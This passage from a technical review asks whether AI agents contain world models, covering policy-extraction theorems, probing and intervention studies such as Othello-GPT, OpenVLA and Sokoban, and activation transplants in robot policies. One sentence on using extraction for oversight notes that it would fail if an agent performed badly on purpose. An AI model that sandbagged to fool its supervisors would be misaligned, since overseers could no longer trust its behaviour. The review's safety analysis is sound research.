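They also trained a separate network to draw a floor plan from the hidden state. Its drawings overlapped with the real open space by 32.5 per cent on average, compared with 12.5 per cent when the hidden state came from a network with random weights. The maps were selective, since the agent's past positions were harder to recover if they were part of a detour that had led nowhere.

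Variety in training mattered here too. An agent trained in a single house with fixed coordinates memorized the shortest routes and failed completely in new houses. Training across many houses, with new coordinates each time, forced the agent to work out the layout as it went.

The result is much weaker for agents that can see. When the agents had a depth camera, floor plans from the trained agent's memory overlapped slightly less with the real ones than plans from a random network did, at 40.1 against 42.9 per cent. The trained agent did better, at 61.8 against 53.1 per cent, on a measure that gives equal weight to open and blocked space. Wijmans and colleagues suspect that sight allows easier solutions, so the agent has less need to build a map. Brooks would have expected this, since an agent that can look again needs to store less. The experiment shows that maps can emerge in memory, but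 it is poor evidence that they do in agents that play from a screen.

Yin and colleagues later tested a vision-based robot policy by editing its video history. When they masked one completed pick-and-place action, the policy's count of completed actions fell by exactly one. When they replaced the relevant footage with video from another attempt, the robot went for the target in the substituted video. The policy clearly uses its past observations, but these were still in the context window as images, so the test doesn't show that the network had built a lasting map or record of its own.

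### Storing the past and predicting the future

A complete video of the last hour records the past almost perfectly, but it does not predict anything by itself. A memory is useful for prediction only if it helps answer questions such as what the agent will find if it opens the left-hand drawer. If a coin stays where someone put it, remembering where it was is nearly the same as predicting where it will be. When the coin can move, as in the two-box example at the start, the agent also has to update what it remembers.

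Mem4Act first trains its robot's memory to reconstruct features of important earlier images and answer questions about what happened, because learning from actions alone only loosely controls what a memory contains. This training rewards accurate storage, but a memory could do well at it without containing anything about the effects of the robot's next move.

The opposite case is a policy that learned to predict video but has no memory. *MemoryVAM* (2026) reports that such a policy collapsed on real robot tasks when the current image didn't show how far the task had progressed. The task might depend on how many times the robot had already repeated a movement, and a policy without memory can't recover that number from an image that doesn't show it, however well it predicts video. With memory added, the policy averaged 78.0 per cent across five test settings.

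Wijmans and colleagues tested how well a small network could infer their blind agents' past and future positions from the hidden state. The network estimated where an agent had been 100 steps earlier with an average error of 1.0 metre, compared with 3.2 metres when it received the hidden state from an unrelated trip. It could also predict the agent's position about ten steps ahead, but much further ahead it did no better than with the unrelated state. This is partly unavoidable, since an agent that knew a corridor was a dead end wouldn't walk down it.

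Predicting the agent's route is also different from predicting what each possible action would do. A further experiment comes closer to testing the second ability. The researchers gave a second agent the transplanted memory but no sense of its own movement, so it had to work out its position from the actions it had taken. It often completed trips of up to five metres. But they had trained the second agent for this task, so some of its ability to work out where each step leads may come from its own weights rather than the transplanted memory.

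## What theory says a capable policy must contain

As mentioned at the start, Richens and colleagues proved that the policy of an agent competent at enough goals encodes approximate transition probabilities. Experiments on particular agents can't show whether every capable agent needs a world model, because the next agent may work differently. The theorem holds whatever the agent's architecture or training, but it sets a demanding standard of competence.

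### The environment, the goals and the agent

The theorem applies to an environment with a finite number of states and at least two actions. The agent always knows the current state, the transition probabilities never change, and the agent can get from any state to any other. A small maze with a door that sometimes sticks fits this description, but a game that never lets the player return to an earlier chapter doesn't.

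The simplest goals are to take a certain action now, to reach a certain state at the next step, or to reach it eventually. Longer goals combine these as sub-goals that the agent must meet in order, and the number of sub-goals is the goal's depth. A goal can also offer alternatives. In one of Richens and colleagues' examples, a maintenance robot must either repair a machine through a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. To choose well, it must consider how likely each option is to succeed.

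The agent itself is a deterministic policy, which always takes the same action given the same history and goal. Two numbers describe its competence: a maximum depth n and a failure rate δ. For every goal of depth n or less, the agent must satisfy

P(agent succeeds) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(best possible agent succeeds)

For example, if the best possible agent would succeed at a goal 60 per cent of the time, an agent with δ = 0.1 must succeed at least 54 per cent of the time. An agent can therefore meet this standard even on a goal that the best possible agent often fails to reach.

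Let p be the true probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state, and let p̂ be the estimate calculated from the policy. The theorem guarantees, for n greater than 1, that

|p̂ − p| ≤ √( 2p(1 − p) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Suppose p is 0.5. With n = 51 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most √(0.5 ÷ 45), or about 0.105, so the estimate must fall between about 0.39 and 0.61. With n = 2 and δ = 0.5, the bound is 1, which is no constraint because two probabilities can never differ by more than 1. To guarantee an error of at most 0.01 at a failure rate of δ = 0.1, the agent would have to be competent at goals with more than 5,500 sub-goals.

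The guarantee is also weak for rare events. If p is 0.01, the bound for n = 51 and δ = 0.1 is about 0.021, roughly twice p, so an agent could meet the standard while acting as if the event never happens.

### Reading a probability out of a policy

The proof uses the method outlined at the start, a choice between two incompatible goals. Suppose a robot is in a kitchen where a stuck drawer opens 30 per cent of the time when the robot pulls it. Someone who knows the robot's policy, but not the drawer, can estimate that figure as follows:

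1. Give the robot a goal that involves pulling the drawer ten times, closing it again whenever it opens.
2. Let the robot satisfy the goal in either of two ways. If its first action is to turn left, the drawer must open at most k times. If it turns right, the drawer must open more than k times.
3. Record which way it turns.
4. Repeat with k = 0, 1, 2 and so on, and find the smallest k at which it turns left.
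5. Divide that k by ten.

| k | Chance of at most k openings | Chance of more than k | Best first action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 | 0.97 | Right |
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.85 | Right |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.62 | Right |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.35 | Left |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.15 | Left |

The best possible agent switches at k = 3, which gives the correct estimate of 0.3. An agent with a failure rate of 0.4 might switch at k = 2, because 0.38 is more than 60 per cent of 0.62. It can't wait until k = 4, because at k = 3 turning right would give it less than 60 per cent of the best chance. The estimate is therefore either 0.2 or 0.3.

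The procedure uses only the robot's first action, so nobody has to watch it pull the drawer. Each pull adds two sub-goals, one for pulling the handle and one for the result, and the first turn adds one more. Ten pulls make a goal of depth 21, and a depth of 51 allows 25 pulls. The agent needs to be competent only at the small set of goals that the procedure uses, not at every goal of that depth. Repeating the procedure for every combination of state, action and next state gives the whole transition function.

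The variety of goals matters because a policy for a single goal reveals much less about the environment. Zhu describes a policy and a world model as two conditional distributions derived from one joint distribution of actions and observations. In general, one doesn't determine the other. If an agent with one fixed goal picks one of 5 actions in each of 20 states, its policy can carry at most about 46 bits of information, far too little to specify the environment's 2,000 transition probabilities with any precision.

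### Agents with only immediate goals

Richens and colleagues' second theorem covers agents whose goals must be met at the next step. Even if such an agent always makes the best choice, its policy does not narrow the range of possible values for any individual transition probability.

Suppose every action available to the robot opens the drawer equally often. Every choice is then equally good, whether the drawer opens 1 per cent of the time or 99 per cent, so no procedure could recover that rate from the policy. The robot's choices can still support comparisons. If it pulls the handle instead of pushing it when told to open the drawer, pulling must work at least as often as pushing, but the robot doesn't need to know how often either works.

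### A test with 20 states and 5 actions

Richens and colleagues tried the extraction method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, in which each action had at most five possible outcomes. Their agents acted at random for 500 to 10,000 steps, estimated the transition probabilities from the results, and planned with those estimates. The extraction method had access only to the agents' choices. It used a simpler set of goals than the proof does, and its guarantee is weaker. The table gives the average error in the recovered probabilities.

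| Maximum goal depth | 500 steps of experience | 2,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.034 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.031 |

Longer goals barely helped with the least experienced agents, whose own estimates were poor. Even the best figure probably reflects the agent's limited experience more than a fault in the method. In 10,000 steps, an agent tries each action in each state about 100 times on average, and estimating the probabilities of five equally likely outcomes from 100 tries gives a typical error of about 0.03.

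All the agents violated the theorem's assumptions. At every depth, they failed completely at some goals, so δ was 1 and the theorem guaranteed nothing. The method still recovered the probabilities fairly well as long as the agents' average failure rate was low, and the error shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n, as in the theorem.

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) later proved a version of the theorem that requires only a low average failure rate, which helps explain this result. In return, this version guarantees only a low average error, so the estimate for any one transition could be badly wrong.

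The experiment is good evidence that the extraction method works in a small environment, but it isn't evidence that agents develop world models on their own, because these agents had explicit ones from the start.

### Containing a model and using one

Suppose the kitchen robot has only memorised a list of answers: turn right when k is 0, 1 or 2, and left when k is 3 or more. The extraction procedure would recover 0.3 from this list. The robot's policy therefore contains that part of a world model in the theorem's sense, even though nothing in the robot calculates what happens when it pulls the handle. Richens and colleagues state that the theorem shows that a model is encoded in the policy, not that the agent uses the model to plan.

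Memorisation becomes less plausible as the number of goals grows. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 combinations of state, action and next state, and ten trials allow 11 values of k. A memorised list would need 22,000 answers, and the agent would also have to carry out the goals. A network that trained on a small fraction of these goals and did well on the rest would need a more compact way to produce the answers, and approximate transition probabilities are an obvious candidate. This is a reasonable expectation about how networks generalise, but it isn't part of the proof.

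Richens, Everitt and Abel (2025) titled the conference version of their paper *General agents need world models*, but "contain" describes the theorem better than "need", which suggests that the agent consults the model. They also conclude that there is no "model-free" path to general agents, which is true if "model-free" means that the policy carries no information about transitions. Developers normally use the term for training without a separate predictive model. The theorem does not rule out producing a general agent this way. It implies only that the finished policy would contain information about transitions.

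The good regulator theorem, which Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published in 1970, has similar weaknesses. Richens and colleagues argue that it establishes much less than the claim people often cite it for, that anything that controls a system well must be a model of that system. It shows that, under strong assumptions, an agent that keeps its environment as predictable as possible must have a deterministic policy, and it treats that policy as the model. A policy that takes the same action in every state could qualify. The newer theorem excludes such cases. For example, a robot that always turned left would have only a 3 per cent chance of success at k = 0, when 97 per cent was possible.

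### Extraction compared with probing

Extraction needs only the ability to set goals and observe actions, so unlike the probes discussed in the next section, it would work on a system whose owner keeps the network private. It recovers the effects of actions, whereas a probe usually recovers a feature of the current state. It also avoids the common doubt about whether the network had the information a probe reports or the probe learned to work it out.

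However, extraction can miss knowledge that a probe would find. If the robot has an accurate estimate of how often the drawer opens but plans badly, the figure extracted from its choices will be misleading. Extraction also can't show where or how the network represents the information.

In the test of use, researchers edit an agent's activations and see whether its behaviour changes to match. Richens and colleagues object that this risks circular reasoning, because the test assumes that the agent will respond competently to the edit, and an agent that can do so must already have a causal model. The objection seems too strong, because the behaviour may not change as predicted, and the test can then count against the presence of a model.

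Richens and colleagues also propose using extraction in safety work. If a capable agent has better information about its environment than its supervisors, the supervisors could extract its world model and use it to check the agent's plans. The extracted model would become more accurate as the agent became more capable. Richens and colleagues leave methods that work at a realistic scale to future research. The guarantee of accuracy would not hold if the agent did badly, by mistake or on purpose, at the goals used to extract the model.

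### Competence that varies from goal to goal

The main published criticism concerns the requirement that one failure rate hold for every goal. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that if a deterministic policy depends only on the current state and is less than optimal, then for any failure rate below 1 there is some goal, possibly a very deep one, on which it does worse than that rate allows. Small shortfalls can add up over many steps. An agent that performs a step 95 per cent as reliably as the best possible agent will perform it 100 times in a row only 0.6 per cent as often.

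This makes the original theorem's premise look unrealistic for long goals, which are the goals that give precise estimates. It doesn't contradict the theorem, which sets a maximum depth and requires competence only on the goals used for extraction.

Lu and colleagues also show why extraction needs independent evidence of competence. Even if an agent performs badly, its behaviour can look good under some false model of the environment. For example, a robot that turns left whenever k is 1 or more would be choosing optimally if the drawer opened 10 per cent of the time. An observer who knows only the robot's choices can't tell whether the drawer rarely opens or the robot has misjudged it.

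Their alternative certifies one transition at a time. They give the agent goals whose best chance of success depends only on that transition, and accept the estimate only if the agent's choices are consistent with the true probability. The bound for certified transitions is much tighter. In one comparison at depth 100, the maximum error was 0.67 percentage points, while the original bound allowed 5.31.

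In a maze with 625 states, Lu and colleagues placed a key and a door at certified transitions, and a pen and paper at transitions that had failed certification. The agent reliably fetched the key and opened the door, but it often got stuck in loops when it had to write on the paper. This suggests that an agent can know a few crucial parts of its environment well and the rest badly. However, certification requires knowing a transition's true probability, or a good estimate of it, in advance, so the method suits auditing an agent in a simulator but can't reveal how an unfamiliar environment works.

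### Randomness and hidden states

The original theorem covers only deterministic policies in fully observed environments. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both restrictions.

Allowing random choices weakens the bound. An agent that tosses a coin to choose between two incompatible goals always has at least half the best possible chance of success, but an observer learns nothing from its choices. Cifuentes therefore requires a failure rate below 0.5. In the earlier example, with p = 0.5, a depth of 51 and δ = 0.1, the maximum error rises from about 0.105 to 0.19.

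Surprisingly, the extension to partial observability holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. The goals still refer to the true states, and the agent has unlimited time, so it can act at random until it happens to perform the required action in the required state. It can do this repeatedly without knowing when it has succeeded. The agent needs knowledge only for its first choice, between "at most k times" and "more than k times".

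In the earlier coin-and-boxes example, this would be like betting on how often the hidden mechanism will move the coin over the next ten steps. The agent needs to know that the coin moves 10 per cent of the time, but not which box holds it now. The result therefore concerns knowledge of the environment's rules and doesn't show that the agent keeps track of its surroundings. Cifuentes points out that if the goals referred to observations instead, an agent in a world where everything looked the same could be optimal without knowing any transition probabilities. The result might also be false if the agent were penalised for taking too long.

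Cifuentes also simplifies the goals. The original proof uses goals that allow every possible order of successes and failures, which for 25 trials means more than 33 million sequences. The new version has a deterministic agent choose between just two sequences at a time, such as one success or several failures in a row, so the agent needs a much narrower range of skills. Suppose an optimal agent would rather bet that the drawer stays shut three times in a row than that it opens once, but would rather bet that it opens once than that it stays shut four times in a row. If p is the probability that the drawer opens, these choices imply that p ≤ (1 − p)³ and p ≥ (1 − p)⁴, so p is between 0.276 and 0.318.

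### When success requires memory

Nayebi asks what an agent must remember when it can't see everything, a question Cifuentes's result leaves open. Here the agent bets on what it will observe after a given series of actions. In the two-box example, it might bet on whether lifting the left lid will reveal the coin. If its memory is the same whichever box the coin went into, it does no better than the reactive policy did. The agent can therefore keep its failure rate on such bets low only if its memory distinguishes the two histories.

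This requires memory that predicts the results of actions, which is close to the persistent predictive state defined at the start. But the requirement covers only the distinctions that the bets test. Simple bets also don't reveal exact probabilities, because an agent bets the same way whether the chance is 0.6 or 0.9. To recover the probability, Nayebi compares each bet with lotteries with known chances of winning. If the agent prefers the coin bet to an 85 per cent lottery but not to a 95 per cent one, it treats the chance as between the two. Even perfect transition probabilities wouldn't determine what would have happened on a particular occasion if the agent had acted differently.

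Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, prove a related result for an agent that has to work in several environments without being told which one it is in. If two environments look the same at some point but call for different actions, an agent that is close enough to optimal in both must have a different memory in each at that point.

They tested this in a small grid world where a corridor leads to a fork. The agent knows whether to take the upper or lower branch, but in half the worlds the up and down actions are swapped. An agent without memory reached the correct end 19 per cent of the time, worse than the 50 per cent expected from guessing, because contradictory training signals kept it from settling on a choice. An agent that saw the last three steps succeeded 88 per cent of the time, and two with recurrent memories succeeded 75 and 78 per cent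 of the time. A recurrent agent that was told which world it was in also succeeded 78 per cent of the time, so much of the recurrent agents' shortfall probably came from training rather than missing information.

When the agents first reached the fork, a probe could not predict from their internal activity which kind of world they were in. After they had tried a branch and returned, its predictions were correct at least 97 per cent of the time for the three agents with memory and no better than chance for the one without.

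Remembering "normal" or "swapped" takes only one bit, much less than a world model. Yamin and colleagues acknowledge this and add a second theorem under which the memory does determine the local transition probabilities. It assumes the memory is enough to predict how well every action would do on a set of one-step test goals. Since those values are predictions about the next state, the assumption already contains most of the conclusion. In the experiment, a decoder that used one recurrent agent's memory was wrong about the next position at the fork 17 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent for always guessing the most common position.

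### Whether game agents meet the conditions

The published results don't show that agents such as SIMA 2 and Lumine meet the original theorem's conditions. Commercial 3D games are only partly visible on the screen, and many contain events that players can't undo. For most tasks, nobody knows how well the best possible agent would do, so nobody can calculate δ. The tests are also mostly short tasks, and success varies widely between them. SIMA 2, for example, was weak in combat.

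To estimate how reliable an agent would have to be, suppose its success rate on each sub-goal is a fixed percentage of the best possible agent's, and that these percentages multiply over a long goal. The table gives the theorem's maximum error for a transition probability of 0.5.

| Relative reliability per sub-goal | 11 sub-goals | 51 sub-goals | 101 sub-goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.40 | No useful limit | No useful limit |
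| 99% | 0.24 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| 99.9% | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.07 |

At 90 per cent reliability, longer goals soon weaken the guarantee, because the failure rate rises faster than the extra depth can compensate for. The theorem's error bound for such an agent never falls much below 0.40. The agent may still have a world model. Its policy might contain accurate information, as the policies in the 20-state experiment did, but the theorem can't establish that it does.

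Developers could test this in a research simulator with known transition probabilities by giving an agent pairs of incompatible goals and recording its choices. If the policy is a language model, they would also need to have it attempt the goals, because it might choose the better bet using facts about drawers or probability from its training text and then fail to open the drawer.

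## Evidence from inside the networks

Researchers who have a network's weights can record its activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next, and look there for information about the world. They don't have to infer what the network represents from its actions.

### How a probe works

To train a probe, researchers run a network on many situations, save the activations from one layer, and label each set with the quantity they are looking for. If x is the list of activations, a linear probe gives each possible answer k the score

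scoreₖ = wₖ · x + bₖ

and picks the answer with the highest score. Training adjusts only the probe's own numbers, w and b, while the network stays fixed. Researchers then test the probe on new situations. Linear probes are small enough to run alongside a working policy, and *Progress Probes P²* (2026) uses them to monitor a robot policy as it acts.

*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews probing and its limitations. A high probe score can mislead for three reasons, and each needs a separate check.

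**The answer may be easy to get from the input.** Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, recommends comparing a probe's score with a floor, the best score achievable from some simple part of the input, and a ceiling, the best achievable from all of it:

share of headroom = (probe's score − floor) ÷ (ceiling − floor)

In the two-box example, the light alone gives a floor of 80 per cent after the first light, and the ceiling is 90 per cent. A probe with 80 per cent accuracy would be no evidence of memory, while one with 88 per cent would recover four fifths of the headroom between floor and ceiling. Garg applied this check to a well-known claim that the language model Llama 2 represents the coordinates of named places. For places in New York City, predicting the coordinates from counts of short letter sequences in the names gave an R² of 0.33, where 0 is no better than always guessing the average.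 The published probes scored 0.22 and 0.36, so they are little evidence for the claim. For places around the world, the probes recovered 63 to 77 per cent of the headroom, which is much better evidence.

**A large probe can learn to compute the answer itself** from other information in the activations. To test for this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed training the same kind of probe on random labels, which it can only memorise. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines selectivity as accuracy on the real labels minus accuracy on the random ones. If a probe scores 95 per cent on the real labels and 90 per cent on the random ones, its accuracy mostly reflects its own capacity. Another check is to probe a copy of the network with random weights.

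**The network may not use the information.** Researchers test for this with the intervention described at the start, in which they edit the activations. For comparison, they also make a random change of the same size, since any large disturbance can alter behaviour. Unused information is a practical problem for robot policies. *Making Future-Predictive Representations Actionable* (2026) reports that in some policies trained to predict the future, the part that produces actions makes only weak use of the predictions.

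### Othello-GPT

Much of the current work follows *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022), which combined probes with interventions. The researchers trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on the board game Othello. Players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board, and each move flips the opposing discs that it traps in a line. The network, Othello-GPT, received only lists of moves, not the board or the rules. After training on 20 million random games, its top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01 per cent of the time. When the researchers removed all games with a particular one of the four possible opening moves from the training data, the error rate was still only 0.02 per cent, so the network hadn't simply memorised games.

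They then trained probes to read whether each square was empty, black or white. The best linear probe misclassified 20.4 per cent of squares on the trained network, not much better than the 26.7 per cent on a network with random weights. A two-layer probe misclassified only 1.7 per cent on the trained network, compared with 25.5 per cent on the random one.

For the intervention, they chose one disc to flip and adjusted the activations x in small steps:

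x ← x − α × ∂L/∂x

Here L measures how far the probe's reading is from the edited board, and α is the step size. They repeated this in successive layers, because later layers otherwise bring back information from before the edit. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the network then predicted moves that were legal on the edited board instead of the real one.

A two-layer probe might have computed part of the board state itself instead of reading it from the network. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, largely removed this doubt by showing that a linear probe works well if discs are labelled as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of as black or white. This encoding is natural for the network to learn because the rules for a legal move are the same for both colours.

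Garg's later check supports the change to "mine or yours" labels. A baseline that uses who placed each disc but ignores flips gets 80 per cent of squares right. The linear probe for black and white gets only 74 per cent, so it gives no evidence that the network tracks flips. With the "mine or yours" labels, the baseline gets 81 per cent and the linear probe gets 99, which closes 92 per cent of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score, calculated from unrounded figures.

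In their paper on definitions, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg note that Othello-GPT relies on many brittle rules of thumb as well as its internal board, so the board explains only part of its behaviour. A high probe score also doesn't guarantee that a network will play reliably. Two-layer probes read more than 90 per cent of the squares correctly in a version trained on human championship games, yet *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa and colleagues, 2024) reports that this version failed immediately when the game was forced onto detours. The version trained on random games played almost perfectly after the same treatment. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) reports that seven language models trained on Othello all learned similar features of the board. The result therefore isn't peculiar to one network, though similar features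 could support either a reliable board or a patchy one.

### Belief states in the activations

An Othello position is certain once the moves are known. In a partly hidden world, a good predictor needs probabilities instead. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream*, looked for them in a transformer trained to predict the next letter from a process with three hidden states. An ideal observer would update its belief η, a list of three probabilities, after each letter x, much as in the two-box example but without a choice of action:

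η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ ÷ (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**)

The table T⁽ˣ⁾ gives the chance of moving from each state to each other state while producing the letter x, and **1** is a column of ones.

A linear map from the network's 64 activations to three probabilities closely reproduced the ideal beliefs, including the fractal pattern they form when plotted in a triangle. Fitting the map on 20 per cent of the data and testing it on the rest gave a similar error. When the researchers shuffled which belief went with which sequence, the map sent every point to the centre of the triangle, so the pattern didn't come from the fitting method.

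The researchers also tested whether the network had learned more than the odds of the next symbol. They used another process, in which each group of three symbols consists of two random bits and a third that is 0 if they match and 1 if they differ. The first bit doesn't affect the odds for the second, but it does affect how the third depends on the second. Distances between the ideal beliefs matched distances inside the network with an R² of 0.95, compared with 0.31 for distances between next-symbol predictions. The network therefore kept distinctions that would matter only later. The researchers had to combine activations from all the layers to find these distinctions, so a probe on the last layer alone would have missed them.

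These results show that the beliefs are present, but not that the network uses them. Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations*, traced such patterns to a constrained form of belief updating in the network's attention layers, which combine information from different positions in the sequence. Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs in feedback*, trained transformers on records of two simulated agents reacting to each other. A linear probe could read a separate belief about each agent, with an R² of at least 0.992. When the researchers replaced the belief about one agent with the belief that a different history would have produced, the network's predictions moved about 98 per cent of the way to what the new belief implied. Partial replacements gave intermediate predictions. The method did not work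 for every process they tried.

Separate beliefs are also far more compact. For five agents of the kind the researchers used, one joint belief takes 59,048 numbers, while five separate beliefs take 40 in total, and the trained networks used about as many dimensions as the separate version needs. The representation became less compact when the researchers hid one agent's outputs in a two-agent process, with the number of dimensions needed to capture 95 per cent of the variation in the activations rising from 16 to 27 on average. Game agents rarely see everything that affects them, so compact beliefs may be harder to learn in a game than in these experiments. Finding such beliefs in a large pretrained model is also much harder, because nobody can calculate the correct ones for comparison.

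### The OpenVLA study

*Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA* (Molinari, Nevali and colleagues, 2025) looked for world representations in a robot policy, a vision-language-action model with seven billion parameters trained by behaviour cloning. OpenVLA receives an image of the scene at every step, so finding the scene in its activations would be trivial. Predicting the next scene would be nearly as easy, because one small arm movement changes little of the image.

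The researchers therefore asked their probes to predict the change. If eₜ is the embedding of the image at step t (the list of numbers that represents it on entering the language model, averaged over all image patches), the target is

Δe = eₜ₊ₖ − eₜ

for K = 1, 3, 10 and 30 steps. They recorded activations from layers 7, 15, 22 and 30 during 400 episodes, 100 from each of four sets of tasks in the LIBERO simulator, and trained linear and two-layer probes on them. The table gives the test R² of the best probe in each case.

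| Task set | 1 step | 3 steps | 10 steps | 30 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long tasks | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| Different goals | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| Different objects | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Different layouts | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.62 |

Probes with access to the activations beat the main baseline, a probe trained on the current embedding alone, for every task set and every value of K. The middle layers generally gave the best results. Two-layer probes were never significantly better than linear ones, which makes it less likely that the probes computed the information themselves instead of reading it from the activations. All 123 probes with a positive R² also beat versions trained on shuffled labels, but this is a weak test.

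The baseline is weaker than it looks. Averaging over patches can blur where things are in the image. The network may have worked out the arm's position before its activations were averaged, so its advantage could come from a better representation of the current scene. Many of the best probes also received both the embedding and the activations, which gave them more information than the baseline.

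Even if the activations do contain information about the future, it may concern only what the policy usually does next. Suppose the robot's hand is above a mug and about to close. If the activations encode "closing on the mug", a probe can learn from other episodes that mugs tend to rise after this. In symbols, it has to learn only the average

expected change = Σₐ π(a | h) × E[Δe | h, a]

where π is the policy's habit and E[Δe | h, a] is the change that would follow a particular action a. A world model has to supply the separate terms of this sum, including those for actions the policy would never choose. Molinari and colleagues' own mathematical argument treats the robot and its policy as one system that runs forward by itself, with no separate input for the action.

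The rise in scores with longer horizons fits this reading. The researchers attribute it to noise, which hides the small changes over one step. But a practised reach for a mug is also easier to predict over 30 steps than the exact jitter in the next step. Fine-tuning OpenVLA on the LIBERO tasks, which should have improved its performance on them, weakened the evidence for a world model. This is some evidence against the idea that the policy relies on the information the probes read.

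A better test would keep the scene fixed and vary the action, for example by checking whether the predicted change would leave the mug on the table if the hand closed five centimetres to the left of it. Jeong, Choi and colleagues (2026) proved in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models* that representations exist from which a linear probe could read the effects of a proposed series of actions, but not that training produces them. Molinari and colleagues made no interventions, because an averaged vector can't be written back into the separate patches it came from. Their results are good evidence that OpenVLA's activations carry information about how an episode will probably continue, but weak evidence that the model can predict the consequences of actions.

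### Plans inside a Sokoban agent

Much stronger evidence comes from the puzzle game Sokoban. The player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid, and one bad push can make the level unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied an agent trained by reinforcement learning alone, with no separate model of the game. The agent's recurrent network has three layers, each with an 8-by-8 grid of memory cells that matches the board, and it updates these cells three times before every move.

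For each square, the researchers trained one probe to read the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, and another to read the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Both probes could also output "never". Each used only the 32 activations at that square and had 160 adjustable numbers. The probes far outperformed similar ones that received the board itself, so the plan was not obvious from the input.

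Together, the readings usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at the same time, and the agent sometimes dropped a route that turned out to be blocked. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps at the start, its plans became more accurate during the wait. A fixed set of responses to the board would not be expected to improve while the board stayed the same.

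The interventions used levels with a short route and a long one, where the agent normally takes the short one. The researchers added the probe's vector for "never" to the squares on the short route, and a direction vector to the start of the long one:

activations at the square ← activations at the square + wₖ

An edit counted as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. The table gives success rates over 200 levels of each type, with random vectors of similar size for comparison.

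| Layer edited | Agent's route | Agent's route, random vector | Box's route | Box's route, random vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The edits control the agent's behaviour, though less reliably for boxes. The researchers marked only the start of the long route, and in their examples the agent filled in the rest of the plan. This is hard to explain if the activations only record a habitual next movement.

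A plan is still not quite a transition function, since it lists what the agent intends to do. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) came closer to finding one by examining the weights of a Sokoban network. They found connections that shift a plan by one square in the direction of each possible move, which amounts to part of a learned transition model. When a planned route runs into a wall, a negative signal travels back along it, erasing the last few steps and letting an alternative develop.

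Signs of planning are unusually easy to find in Sokoban because the whole board is visible, the agent receives it as symbols instead of an image, and the network's layout matches the grid. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in a simplified Pac-Man and in a different type of network, but they leave open whether a general-purpose agent would learn to plan in an arbitrary environment. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, found that the chess program Leela's network represents good future moves, and that its choice of move depends on those representations in some positions.

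### Moving activations between robot tasks

In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) report the main negative result for vision-language-action models. They recorded a policy's activations during one task, then inserted them into the policy when it had a different scene and instruction. The robot should look for a cup in the new scene if the activations represented the goal "pick up the cup", but repeat the old movement if they specified a path through space.

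The robot mostly repeated the recorded movement. With π0.5, a policy that attaches a separate action generator to a vision-language model, it followed the recorded path 99.6 per cent of the time. The rates were 96.4 and 99.8 per cent for two other models, and 52.1 and 57.0 per cent for the last two. These rates exclude moments when the recorded and new paths were too alike to tell apart. Including them lowers the rate for one of the three most affected models to 52.8 per cent. Random changes of the same size had no such effect.

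The researchers repeated the test on a real robot arm. In 26 of 26 attempts, activations recorded during one task made the arm do that task instead of the one it was instructed to do. With the tasks reversed, this happened in 18 of 26 attempts. The researchers then moved the object 10 to 15 centimetres from its recorded position. In all 50 attempts the arm went to the old position, sometimes closing its hand on air.

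Grant and colleagues conclude that such policies store movements tied to fixed coordinates. Their conclusion is convincing for the layers they replaced, which lie near the end of the action generator, where the policy has probably already turned the scene into a movement. Earlier layers may still contain a useful description of the scene. Without the transplanted activations, the same arm went to the object's new position, so the policy was using visual input.

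Their work also shows that information can be readable from a model's activations yet fail to guide its behaviour. A linear probe could tell which type of instruction a model had received with over 99 per cent accuracy, but when π0.5 was told not to do a task, it did it anyway in 29 of 30 attempts. π0.5 did depend on the instruction, since on one set of tasks a blank prompt cut its success from 92.6 to 5.8 per cent. The policy seems to use the instruction to pick a familiar task, without taking in the "not". When the prompt was blank, editing the activations at the instruction's position restored the right goal in four of five models.

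*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) found that π0.5's activations stayed fairly stable when the instruction was changed or removed. But the layers that changed most were not always the ones that most affected the action, so the size of a change inside a network does not reliably indicate how much it matters.

### The four tests

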